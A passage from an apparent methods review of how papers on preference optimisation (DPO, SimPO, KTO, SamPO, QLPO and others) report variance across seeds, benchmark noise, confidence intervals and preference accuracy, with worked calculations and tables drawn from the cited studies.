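| DPO | 49.08 | 0.61 | 0.75 | ± 1.85 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 1.78 | 2.18 | ± 5.43 |

The mix of divisors may come from software defaults. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, divides by n by default, whereas pandas, a library for handling tables, divides by n − 1. In this case the choice of divisor does not change the order of the methods, and it changes the figure much less than converting a standard deviation to a 95% interval does.

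Li also trained DPO twice on the model with 3 billion parameters. The scores were 16.45% and 12.43%, which the paper reports as 14.44 ± 2.01. With two runs, a standard deviation calculated by dividing by n is always half the distance between the scores, so 14.44 ± 2.01 only restates the two results. The sample standard deviation is 2.84. The standard error is also 2.01, so a reader who mistook the printed figure for a standard error would still have the right number.

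The interval from one score to the other contains the long-run mean only half the time, because two runs are as likely to fall on the same side of the mean as on opposite sides. The 95% interval needs a multiplier of 12.7, which gives 14.4 ± 25.5. That range includes negative accuracies, which are impossible, so two runs give almost no information about the mean except that it is probably somewhere near them.

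The larger model's seed-42 results may come from the original runs, made before Li fixed the sampler. Its DPO score with that seed is exactly the same as before the fix, and so is its SimPO score of 6.90%, whereas every score at 1.5 billion parameters changed. If the seed-42 results are from the original runs, the two DPO runs still used different data orders, because the original runs all shuffled with seed 0.

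### How well a few runs measure the spread

A standard deviation from three runs is itself a rough estimate. If scores are normal, the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation σ:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \;<\; \sigma \;<\; s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

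The two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of that distribution. For three runs they are 7.38 and 0.0506, so σ lies between 0.52 and 6.3 times the estimate. The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs, along with the half-width of the interval for the mean.

| Runs | Multiplier t | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
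|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the confidence interval for the mean, mostly because five runs give a better estimate of the spread.

The intervals for the standard deviation extend much further above the estimate than below it. Three runs can easily give similar results by chance, and their standard deviation falls below the true value in 63% of cases, or 78% if one divides by n instead of n − 1. A standard deviation from a few runs is therefore more likely to understate a method's variability than to overstate it.

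For DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, the three-run estimate of 0.75 is compatible with a true standard deviation between 0.4 and 4.7 points. Li's paper also reports a standard deviation of 2.27 over five seeds for the same method, model size and benchmark, in its study of 20 loss functions. The p-values in that part of the paper fit division by n − 1. This second estimate is three times the first. If the true spread were the same in both experiments, the five-run figure would exceed the three-run figure by at least this factor about 10% of the time. The gap could therefore be due to chance, but it could also reflect a difference between the experiments, because it is unclear what the seeds changed in the larger study.

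Claims about which method is more stable need even more caution. Li calls IPO the most stable method in the corrected runs, and KTO and SimPO the least stable. When two methods have the same true spread and three runs each, one standard deviation is at least twice the other in 40% of cases. With five methods, the largest and smallest standard deviations tend to differ even more. SimPO's variance is 64 times IPO's, well below the ratio of about 202 that Hartley's test, a standard check for unequal variances, would require for five groups of three. In the larger study, IPO again had one of the smallest spreads (0.75), which supports Li's view of IPO. But DPO's spread, which was well below those of KTO and SimPO in the corrected runs, was slightly above them in the larger study.

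Li also suggests that training may be less stable at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, because DPO's spread was 2.01 for the larger model and 0.61 for the smaller. Calculated with n − 1 instead of n, the spreads are 2.84 from two runs and 0.75 from three. If the true spreads were equal, a ratio this large in this direction would occur about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that model size has an effect. The larger model also often gave correct answers in a format that the strict scoring rejected. Before Li trained it, it scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under a more tolerant rule. The difference between its two DPO runs may therefore reflect formatting more than mathematical ability.

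### What the brackets in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard tables contain

Tables of chat benchmark results often include a measure of uncertainty even though each method was trained only once. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for Arena-Hard and, for AlpacaEval 2, a column headed "STD", which they describe as the standard deviation of the win rate. In describing the training, they list the learning rates, batch sizes and other settings they searched, but mention no repeated runs.

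Readers can infer what the column probably contains from its values. For a win rate p made up of clear wins and losses, the standard error over 805 prompts is √(p(1 − p)/805). If the judge gives probabilities instead, the standard error for the same p is at most this large. The table compares this upper limit with some of the printed values, all in percentage points.

| Model | Raw win rate | Printed "STD" | Largest possible standard error over 805 prompts |
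|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base, SFT | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-Base, DPO | 15.5 | 1.1 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 20.3 | 1.2 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO | 40.5 | 1.4 | 1.73 |
| Mistral-Base, SFT | 6.2 | 1.1 | 0.85 |

In the first four rows, the printed value rises with the win rate and stays a little below the limit. A standard error over prompts would behave this way, but there is no reason to expect a standard deviation between training runs to follow the same curve. The column also can't be the standard deviation of the individual prompt scores, which would be about 1.4 × √805, or 40 points.

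The last row does not fit, since 1.1 is above the limit. This may be a mistake. The same appendix also differs from the main results table on R-DPO's Arena-Hard score in the same Mistral setting, which is 9.9 in the appendix and 8.0 in the table.

"STD" in this table is therefore most likely the standard error of one trained model's win rate. It includes variation from the choice of prompts and from random decoding, since the models sampled one answer per prompt (at a temperature of 0.9 for the Llama models). It does not include variation between training runs. Meng and colleagues report no significant outliers or instability in these values, but a standard error over prompts would look the same even if a method's results changed greatly from one training seed to the next.

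An interval like Arena-Hard's also needs only one trained model, and is usually calculated by bootstrapping. A program draws judgments at random from the existing ones, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, and recalculates the win rate. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Bootstrap intervals need not be symmetrical, and many published ones are not. For example, SimPO's score of 23.4 on Llama-3-Base has an interval from 21.6 to 25.4. Whatever the exact method, neither benchmark evaluates more than one model per row.

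Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) report the same kinds of figures in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained models with eight preference methods, using a common procedure, and found that many of the claimed differences between the methods disappeared. For each method, they tried at least six values of β, in most cases with several learning rates, and reported the best configuration. Their description of the training mentions no repeated seeds. The AlpacaEval 2 columns are headed "std". The Arena-Hard column is headed "CI" and gives the distances from the score to the lower and upper ends of the interval, rather than the ends themselves.

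In one of their experiments, a DPO model based on Llama 3.1 8B had a raw win rate of 20.0 with a "std" of 1.18. At that win rate, the standard error over 805 prompts can be at most 1.41, so the "std" again fits a standard error over prompts. The same model had an LC win rate of 23.4 with a "std" of 0.85. The smaller figure is plausible because the length correction may remove part of the variation between prompts.

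For Mistral 7B, however, the "std" of the LC win rate was 0.06 for the best method, IPO, compared with about 1.2 to 1.3 for raw win rates in the same setting. 805 prompts seem too few to determine a win rate to within 0.06 points. The table and its caption do not explain the difference, so these values are unsafe to use in further calculations.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the methods perform about equally well on their smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, because the confidence intervals overlap. If the intervals leave out training variance, they understate the true uncertainty. That would strengthen the case that the data do not separate the methods, but it would not show that the methods are equal.

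The omission matters more when someone uses such figures to argue that one method beats another. Suppose, using an invented value, that retraining adds a standard deviation of 1 point to SimPO's win rate on Llama-3-Base. Combining this with the printed 1.2 gives a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.6 points for a single run. If retraining added a standard deviation of 3 points instead, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the printed figure would account for only about a seventh of the variance.

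### Three seeds for one method and one for the other

Some papers repeat runs only for their own method. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed SamPO, a variant of DPO that aims to stop models from writing ever longer answers. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens in an answer, so a longer answer contributes more terms. SamPO randomly samples only as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains. An iterative version also updates the reference model during training.

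An appendix on random seeds reports results for Iterative SamPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with seeds 42, 123 and 2024, next to a single DPO run. The paper gives the individual scores but no standard deviation, so the last row below adds it. The average covers five tests with reference answers, including GSM8K.

| Run | GSM8K | Average of five tests | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
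| DPO | 75.59 | 62.76 | 23.34 | 23.20 |
| Iterative SamPO, seed 42 | 77.81 | 65.55 | 30.68 | 35.14 |
| Iterative SamPO, seed 123 | 78.01 | 65.77 | 29.70 | 34.41 |
| Iterative SamPO, seed 2024 | 77.56 | 65.57 | 29.97 | 34.01 |
| Standard deviation of the three runs | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the experiment confirms SamPO's stability and effectiveness. The evidence is good for the comparison in the table. SamPO's mean LC win rate of 34.5 is 11.3 points above DPO's. Even if the true standard deviation were 3.6 points, the upper end of its 95% interval, the lead would be about three times that. DPO's spread is unknown, but it would have to be very large to explain the gap.

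The evidence is much weaker for smaller leads in the same paper. In the main results table, the ordinary version of SamPO has an LC win rate of 32.01, and SimPO has 31.29. Each score comes from one run, and the 0.7-point lead is about the size of the standard deviation of Iterative SamPO's scores across seeds. The seed experiment did not include ordinary SamPO or SimPO.

The appendix also does not specify what the seeds changed. Unlike DPO, SamPO selects tokens at random, and the paper calls the experiment a study of "sampling seeds". If the team changed only the token sampling and kept the data order fixed, the experiment would miss part of the training variance.

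The main results table gives the scores for seed 42. Of the three seeds, this one scored highest on both AlpacaEval 2 measures but lowest on the average of the five tests, so there is no clear sign that the team picked its best run. Seed 42's LC win rate is 0.6 points above the mean of all three seeds. A paper with several runs can avoid doubts about selection by reporting their mean.

### Reporting practice in five papers

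The table below summarises eight experiments from five papers on preference optimisation, including the study by Kim and colleagues in which only the decoding seed changed. The papers are not a representative sample, so the table cannot show how common each practice is.

| Experiment | Runs per method | What the printed figure covers | Form of the figure | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
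| Meng and colleagues, chat benchmarks | No repeats mentioned | Prompts and decoding, most likely | "STD" and 95% interval | No sign of instability |
| Lu and colleagues, seed appendix | 3 for Iterative SamPO, 1 for DPO | Token sampling, perhaps also data order | Individual scores | SamPO is stable and effective |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, chat benchmarks | No repeats mentioned | Prompts and decoding, most likely | "std" and "CI" | Methods are similar on the 3B model |
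| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | 1, with 5 decoding seeds | Decoding | Standard deviation | Comparisons are robust to sampling |
| Li, original runs | 3, in effect 1 | Almost nothing | Standard deviation, mostly 0.0 | Withdrawn as a measure of variance |
| Li, corrected 1.5B runs | 3 | Data order | Individual scores and standard deviation (n) | Original ranking holds |
| Li, corrected 3B runs | 2 for DPO, 1 for the others | Data order | Individual scores and standard deviation (n) | DPO may be less stable at this size |
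| Li, 20 loss functions | 5 | Unclear | Standard deviation (n − 1) | No variant is significantly better than DPO |

A figure of about 1 point could appear in almost any of these rows, but its meaning would depend on the source of variation in the third column. A reader comparing such figures across papers could conclude that one method is more stable when the figures only measure different sources of variation.

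The individual scores are the most useful entries in the table because they take little space and let readers calculate whichever statistic they need. Li printed the score for each seed, so readers can see that some standard deviations use n as the divisor and others use n − 1, and can recalculate them all the same way. The "std" values for Mistral 7B look wrong, but readers cannot correct them because the individual scores are not given.

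## Variation on single benchmarks and in benchmark averages

The standard deviation across a group of runs differs between benchmarks. The three Iterative SamPO runs, for example, varied almost five times as much in their LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as in their average over five tests. A small spread in one benchmark score or average is therefore weak evidence that the others are stable. An average can also stay the same while the individual scores change.

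### Two seeds per method in CaveBench

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images can work out what happened to a physical apparatus. The model sees pictures of the inside of the apparatus before and after each of one to six events, such as a heater moving under a plate. It must name the controls that caused each event, and an answer is marked correct only if it gets every event right. There are 1,180 questions, with 190 each for one and two events and 200 for each length from three to six.

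The team fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B and then applied DPO, SimPO and KTO separately to the result. They trained SimPO and KTO twice each, with different training seeds. Both runs of a method started from the same model and used the same preference data, so the seed could change only the data order and perhaps the dropout. The team also used 100 validation episodes to choose which checkpoint to test, and this choice may have added to the differences between runs.

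| Correct answers (%) | SimPO, first run | SimPO, second run | KTO, first run | KTO, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event | 87.4 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| 2 events | 72.6 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| 3 events | 65.0 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| 4 events | 57.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 41.5 |
| 5 events | 32.0 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| 6 events | 31.5 | 32.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| All questions | 57.2 | 57.2 | 47.8 | 50.3 |

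The two SimPO runs have the same overall score, and converting the percentages back to counts gives exactly 675 correct answers for each. Their results differ by question type. The second run had two fewer correct answers on one-event questions, four fewer on four-event questions, and six more on the longer and three-event questions combined. The equal totals are a coincidence, and a third seed would probably give a different one.

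The KTO runs had 564 and 594 correct answers. Of the 30 extra correct answers in the second run, 13 came from the 200 four-event questions and 13 from the 200 five-event questions. The two runs had the same score on six-event questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the variation between seeds is concentrated at particular lengths and can disappear in a pooled score. That describes these four runs well, but two runs per method are too few to show that scores on four- and five-event questions generally vary more, since another pair of seeds might differ at other lengths. A gap of 13 answers also still needs a significance test.

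The choice of questions also affects the ranking. DPO, which is not in the seed table, scored 56.5% overall, with eight fewer correct answers than SimPO. On three-event questions alone, SimPO came last with an average of 65.8%, behind KTO's average of 68.0% and DPO's score of 69.0%. On six-event questions, each SimPO run scored more than twice as high as either KTO run.

### Disagreement on single questions

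Two runs with the same score need not answer the same questions correctly. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that classifies text rather than generating it, on 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE language-understanding benchmarks, using five seeds per task (42, 52, 62, 72 and 82). They measured the macro effect as the spread in accuracy across the five runs, and the micro effect as the share of test questions on which each pair of runs gave the same prediction.

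Simple arithmetic connects the two measures. Suppose that two runs disagree on a share *d* of *N* two-choice questions, so that one run is right and the other wrong on *dN* of them. If the questions vary independently, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The difference in correct answers then has a variance of *dN*. Since this is the difference between two equally variable runs, each run contributes half of the variance. As a share of all questions, the standard deviation of one run's accuracy is

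$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2N}}$$

The table compares this prediction with the spread that Zhou and colleagues measured on seven two-choice tasks. The paper calls this spread "variance", but the formula takes a square root, so the values are standard deviations (with *n* as the divisor).

| Task | Test questions | Mean accuracy | Measured standard deviation | Two runs disagree on | Predicted standard deviation |
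|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 40,430 | 92.0 | 0.07 | 4.0% | 0.07 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 94.5 | 0.16 | 3.2% | 0.17 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 85.1 | 0.24 | 5.2% | 0.28 |
| WiC | 638 | 68.4 | 2.83 | 20.9% | 1.3 |
| MultiRC | 4,848 | 79.0 | 12.21 | 23.8% | 0.5 |
| COPA | 100 | 73.2 | 12.83 | 32.4% | 4.0 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE version) | 277 | 69.6 | 18.22 | 28.2% | 2.3 |

The prediction is close to the measured value for the first three tasks. Two BoolQ runs disagreed on about 170 questions, but most of these disagreements cancelled out in the accuracy score, so the runs typically differed by only about 12 correct answers.

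For the last four tasks, the measured spread is much larger than predicted, so the results on many questions must have changed together. On RTE, three runs with 84.5% and two with 47.3% would produce exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. A score of 47.3% is about what guessing achieves, which suggests that two runs failed to learn the task. The GLUE version of the same task averaged 84.0%, which fits this explanation. One failed run near 55% and four runs near 85% would account for the MultiRC figures. A standard deviation is a poor summary of such results because no run scores near the mean.

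A few of the consistency figures in Zhou and colleagues' paper cannot be right. Two runs with an average accuracy of 90.34% must both be correct on at least 80.7% of the questions, but the paper reports 52.33% for MRPC, a paraphrase task with that accuracy. For CB, a task with three possible answers, the reported accuracy of 98.8% is also incompatible with agreement on only 91.6% of questions. Zhou and colleagues use MRPC to argue that similar accuracy does not imply similar predictions, but BoolQ is better evidence for this.

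The study also found that no seed, including the popular 42, was better than the others across tasks. Results tended to vary less between seeds when the training set was larger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

These spreads should not be used as estimates for DPO or SimPO, which start from a model that can already answer the prompts. Fine-tuning RoBERTa for classification adds a new output layer with random weights, and a run can fail completely if training starts badly. Zhou and colleagues also list the single model and the five seeds as limitations. The arithmetic of disagreement still applies to any benchmark that marks answers right or wrong.

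If questions vary independently, the spread between runs cannot exceed the usual standard error from the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a language-model project in which the data and settings stayed the same between runs, but the seed changed the initial LoRA weights and the data order. With greedy decoding, the spread between runs was roughly twice this standard error, so the seeds must have shifted results on many questions in the same direction.

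### Why some benchmarks are noisier than others

The number of questions has the most predictable effect on the spread of scores between runs. If two runs disagree on 10% of questions and the disagreements are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is 0.6 points on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and 3.5 points on a test with 40 problems. Halving the spread takes four times as many questions. Adding questions helps much less when a run does better or worse on many questions together, as in the MultiRC result.

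Scores close to 0% or 100% leave little room for variation. If two runs both score 96%, at most 8% of the questions can be right in one run and wrong in the other. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B solved one of the 200 six-event questions in CaveBench. Repeated runs of a method that scored at that level would vary very little, but this would not show that the training was stable. Such a benchmark would also fail to show most differences between methods.

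All-or-nothing scoring can amplify a small change. If a model identifies each event correctly 77% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves 35% of four-event questions (0.77⁴). At 80% per event, it solves 41%, so a three-point improvement per event raises the score by six points. Strict answer-format rules can have a similar effect, and probably did for Li's 3-billion-parameter model.

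*Signal and Noise* measures how the scoring rule affects a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio for models that have only been pretrained. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, and noise as the standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints of a training run, with both divided by the mean score. For models with one billion parameters, the ratio on GSM8K was 1.2 when the researchers counted correct answers and 7.0 when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The same change raised the ratio on MBPP, a programming test, from 2.0 to 41.8.

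The same researchers looked for a way to estimate noise that takes less compute than repeated training. They trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more variation between data orders also had more variation among the last checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). A team that can do only one run could therefore score its last few checkpoints to see which benchmarks are likely to be noisy. Nobody appears to have checked this relationship for preference optimisation, where training is much shorter and the learning rate often falls close to zero by the end.

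However, a benchmark's noise can vary between studies. BoolQ had the smallest spread of the six SuperGLUE tasks in the RoBERTa study, but *Signal and Noise* gives it as an example of a benchmark with high noise between checkpoints. The two studies used different models and obtained answers in different ways. A team therefore needs to measure noise with models and scoring rules like its own.

### AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

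On chat benchmarks, a new run produces new answers, and the judge may also change its verdict on similar ones. Both effects count as disagreement in the formula above. If, for illustration, 30% of verdicts changed from one run to the next and the changes were independent, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 1.7 points on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts if each had one verdict. Real values could be lower because both benchmarks use graded verdicts, or higher if some runs are better or worse overall.

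Measurements over training seeds are scarce for these benchmarks. The raw win rates of the three Iterative SamPO runs on AlpacaEval 2 had a standard deviation of 0.51 points. If every verdict were a clear win or loss, this would correspond to only 4% of verdicts changing between runs. That seems low for newly written answers, so the runs may have been close by chance, or the seeds may have changed only part of the training. The three results are also compatible with a true standard deviation as high as 3.2 points.

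Other papers report uncertainty figures for these benchmarks that, like the "STD" column in the SimPO paper, describe one trained model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports standard errors from the official AlpacaEval 2 software. For 14 of the 16 models, these almost exactly match the error expected from sampling 805 prompts, for example 0.39 points at a win rate of 1.2% and 1.32 points at 16.8%. *ConfPO* (2025), which proposes training only on selected tokens, gives a "standard deviation" of 1.3 for DPO at a win rate of 16.0%, which also matches the expected sampling error. Its table also lists an Arena-Hard score of 5.8 with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 8.0, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

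The ranking of methods can also differ between benchmarks. *AdaDPO* trained its method and DPO with 16 combinations of learning rate and β and reported the strongest configuration of each. AdaDPO had the highest LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (48.3%), but DPO scored higher than AdaDPO on Arena-Hard (42.9% against 41.5%). The Arena-Hard intervals overlap widely (41.1 to 44.6 for DPO and 39.7 to 43.1 for AdaDPO), and the paper treats the two methods as indistinguishable on that benchmark.

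### The variance of an average

Papers often combine several benchmarks into one average score. Let X₁ to X_B be the scores of one run on *B* benchmarks, with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_B across runs. The variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{B^2}\left(\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2 + 2\sum_{b<c}\operatorname{Cov}(X_b, X_c)\right)$$

The covariance Cov(X_b, X_c) is positive if runs that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, and negative if they tend to do worse. It equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If all benchmarks have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes

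$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

If six benchmarks are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard deviation of 2/√6 = 0.82 points. With a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 2 × √(3.5/6) = 1.53, so averaging removes less than a quarter of the spread. Adding more benchmarks with the same standard deviation and correlation cannot bring it below 2 × √0.5 = 1.41. Positive correlations are likely when benchmarks test similar skills or when a run is better or worse overall.

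A single noisy benchmark can also cause most of the variation in an average. If five independent benchmarks each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their average has a standard deviation of 0.22. Adding a small test with a standard deviation of 4 points raises this to 0.69, about three times as high. The test may still be worth including if it covers an important skill.

Researchers rarely know the covariances, but they can account for all of them by calculating the average for each run and then taking the standard deviation of these averages. The next table, which treats the six question lengths as six benchmarks with equal weight, shows how much the covariances matter in the CaveBench runs.

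| Calculation | SimPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six standard deviations | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Six standard deviations combined as if independent | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Average within each run, then standard deviation across runs | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Only the last row describes how much the average score changed. For SimPO, gains and losses cancelled, so assuming independence overstates the spread. The same assumption understates the spread for KTO, because the large changes on four- and five-event questions went in the same direction. These questions come from the same 200 simulated episodes, which may explain why their scores moved together. The values are very rough because there are only two runs, but the order of the calculation would matter just as much with ten.

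Another mistake is to pool all the scores and calculate a single standard deviation. For the twelve KTO scores this gives about 30 points, almost all of which arises because six-event questions are harder than one-event questions.

Averaging can shrink the differences between methods as well as the spread, so an average with a smaller spread is not always better at telling methods apart. In *Signal and Noise*, the average of all 30 tasks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.0, while TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, had a ratio of 27.9 on its own. A selection of 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also had a higher ratio than the whole exam. Choosing such a subset after seeing which method wins on it would bias the comparison, so the choice needs to be based on other models or earlier experiments.

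### Accuracy and length in the QLPO study

*QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages scores within each run before calculating the spread. The study concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not DPO or SimPO. The standard method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. QLPO generates 16 answers and selects eight for training, favouring short correct answers and long incorrect ones in the selection. This should teach the model to be brief without an explicit length penalty.

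The team trained both methods with three seeds on each of two models and tested the final checkpoints on five reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the five-benchmark average across seeds.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | QLPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy | 68.7 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | +0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Length in tokens | 9,256 ± 1,076 | 6,753 ± 830 | −27.0% |
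| Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 43.0 ± 0.7 | 43.4 ± 0.6 | +0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Length in tokens | 2,095 ± 245 | 1,071 ± 182 | −48.9% |

The accuracy gains are smaller than the typical deviation of a single run from the mean across runs. The reductions in length are more than twice the corresponding deviation for the larger model and more than four times for the smaller one. Chen and colleagues likewise call the accuracy differences small relative to variation between seeds and base their claim on length. A small loss in accuracy would also be compatible with these spreads, so the data do not prove that accuracy is unchanged.

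Accuracy differs more between the methods on single benchmarks than on average. On the smaller model, QLPO was 3.0 points ahead of GRPO on OlympiadBench and 1.8 ahead on MATH-500, but 1.5 behind on GSM8K and 1.1 behind on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average answer length depends heavily on the benchmarks with the longest answers. For GRPO on the larger model, GPQA alone contributes 42% of it.

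Chen and colleagues attribute the few losses of accuracy on the harder benchmarks to ordinary variation in training. Their seed table cannot confirm this directly, because it contains only the spread of the average. If the five benchmarks are equally noisy, a standard deviation of 0.7 points for their average implies one of 1.6 points on each benchmark if they are independent, and 0.9 points if the correlation between each pair is 0.5. A loss of 1.1 points on GPQA would not be unusual in either case, but the scores for each seed and benchmark would allow a direct check without these assumptions.

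## How preference accuracy varies between runs

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out answer pairs in which a model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer. Researchers can compute it from the log-probabilities of existing answers, so it takes less compute than a win rate and has no noise from decoding or judging. Models from two runs can rank the same pairs equally well and still generate different answers, so a stable preference accuracy does not guarantee a stable win rate.

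### When a pair counts as correctly ranked

With DPO's implicit reward, a pair counts as correct if

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) \;>\; \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead:

$$\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} \;>\; \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

The constant β multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. SimPO's margin γ affects accuracy only through its influence on training, because Meng and colleagues count a pair as correct whenever the preferred answer has the higher reward, however small the difference. If the rewards differ by 0.6 and the margin is 1, the pair falls short of the training target but still counts as correct.

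*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives half credit for ties. At the start of DPO training, the model equals the reference model and every pair is tied, so accuracy is 50% with half credit but 0% under the strict inequality above. SimPO's accuracy before training instead depends on how the SFT checkpoint ranks the pairs.

The two rewards can rank the same pair differently. The next table shows both for one invented model, with β = 0.1 for DPO and β = 2 for SimPO.

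| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, model | Log-probability, reference | DPO reward | SimPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, preferred | 80 | −120 | −126 | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| Pair 1, rejected | 50 | −60 | −58 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Pair 2, preferred | 50 | −60 | −55 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Pair 2, rejected | 80 | −120 | −121 | 0.1 | −3.0 |

Equal preference accuracies are weak evidence that a DPO model and a SimPO model behave alike, because the two models can rank different pairs correctly. Suppose a test set has two pairs, and DPO's reward ranks only the first correctly while SimPO's ranks only the second correctly. Both models then have an accuracy of 50%, but they disagree on both pairs.

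A third measure, *ranking accuracy*, often goes by a similar name. It is the share of pairs in which the model gives the whole preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, scored 42% on one validation set. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length, which ranks the answers as SimPO's reward does, raised this to 54%.

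DPO can reach a low loss without correcting such rankings. In pair 1, the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 68 higher than the preferred one. After training, the preferred answer's DPO reward is 0.8 higher, so the pair counts as correct by implicit reward, and the loss is 0.37. According to a theorem in the same paper, the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one only when the loss on this pair falls to 0.0011. In a DPO run on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order when validation loss was lowest.

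Accuracy on training pairs is a poor measure of variance between runs because it can approach 100%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares implicit reward models, which derive their scores from log-probabilities as DPO does, with conventional ones. Both kinds ranked more than 99.3% of their training pairs correctly. Runs in that range differ by less than 0.7 percentage points in training accuracy, even if they would rank new pairs quite differently.

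### Sampling error and variation between runs

As with win rates, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *N* independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 70% accuracy, it is about 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 pairs and 1.0 on 2,000. But the pairs may not be independent. UltraFeedback, for example, has four answers per prompt, which can form up to six pairs. When a test set includes several pairs from each prompt, the standard error is larger than the formula gives.

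If all the runs use the same pairs, the spread between runs depends on how many pairs they rank differently and does not include this error. When two runs disagree on 10% of 2,000 pairs and the disagreements are independent, the earlier formula √(d/2N) gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points for a single run's accuracy. If they disagree on 5%, the standard deviation is 0.35 points.

Suppose three runs score 69.8%, 70.0% and 70.2% on the same 2,000 pairs. Their standard deviation of 0.2 points suggests that retraining changes the score little on these pairs. The accuracy on new pairs is uncertain by more than 0.2 points, because all three runs could easily score near 69%, or all near 71%, on another 2,000 pairs.

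Published accuracies often lack the detail needed to judge small gaps. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports UltraFeedback accuracies for DPO and five variants on Llama-3.1-8B. Plain DPO scores 69.0%, four variants score between 69.0% and 71.0%, and one reaches 82.0%. All six scores are whole numbers, so they were probably either rounded or measured on about 100 pairs. A test set of 100 pairs would give a standard error of 4.6 points, more than twice the gap between 69% and 71%. Rounding could hide half-point differences between runs.

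*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests how well methods work with wrong labels by training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in some pairs. At five rates of random swapping, DPO's accuracies are 63.3%, 62.3%, 62.9%, 58.5% and 57.0%. When the chance of a swap depends on answer length, they are 63.3%, 51.7%, 54.3%, 54.3% and 52.0%. If the rates are in ascending order, accuracy in the length-dependent case rises by 2.6 points between the second and third rates, even though more labels are wrong. Either variation between runs or the interaction between swaps and length could cause this rise, and one value per rate is not enough to tell which.

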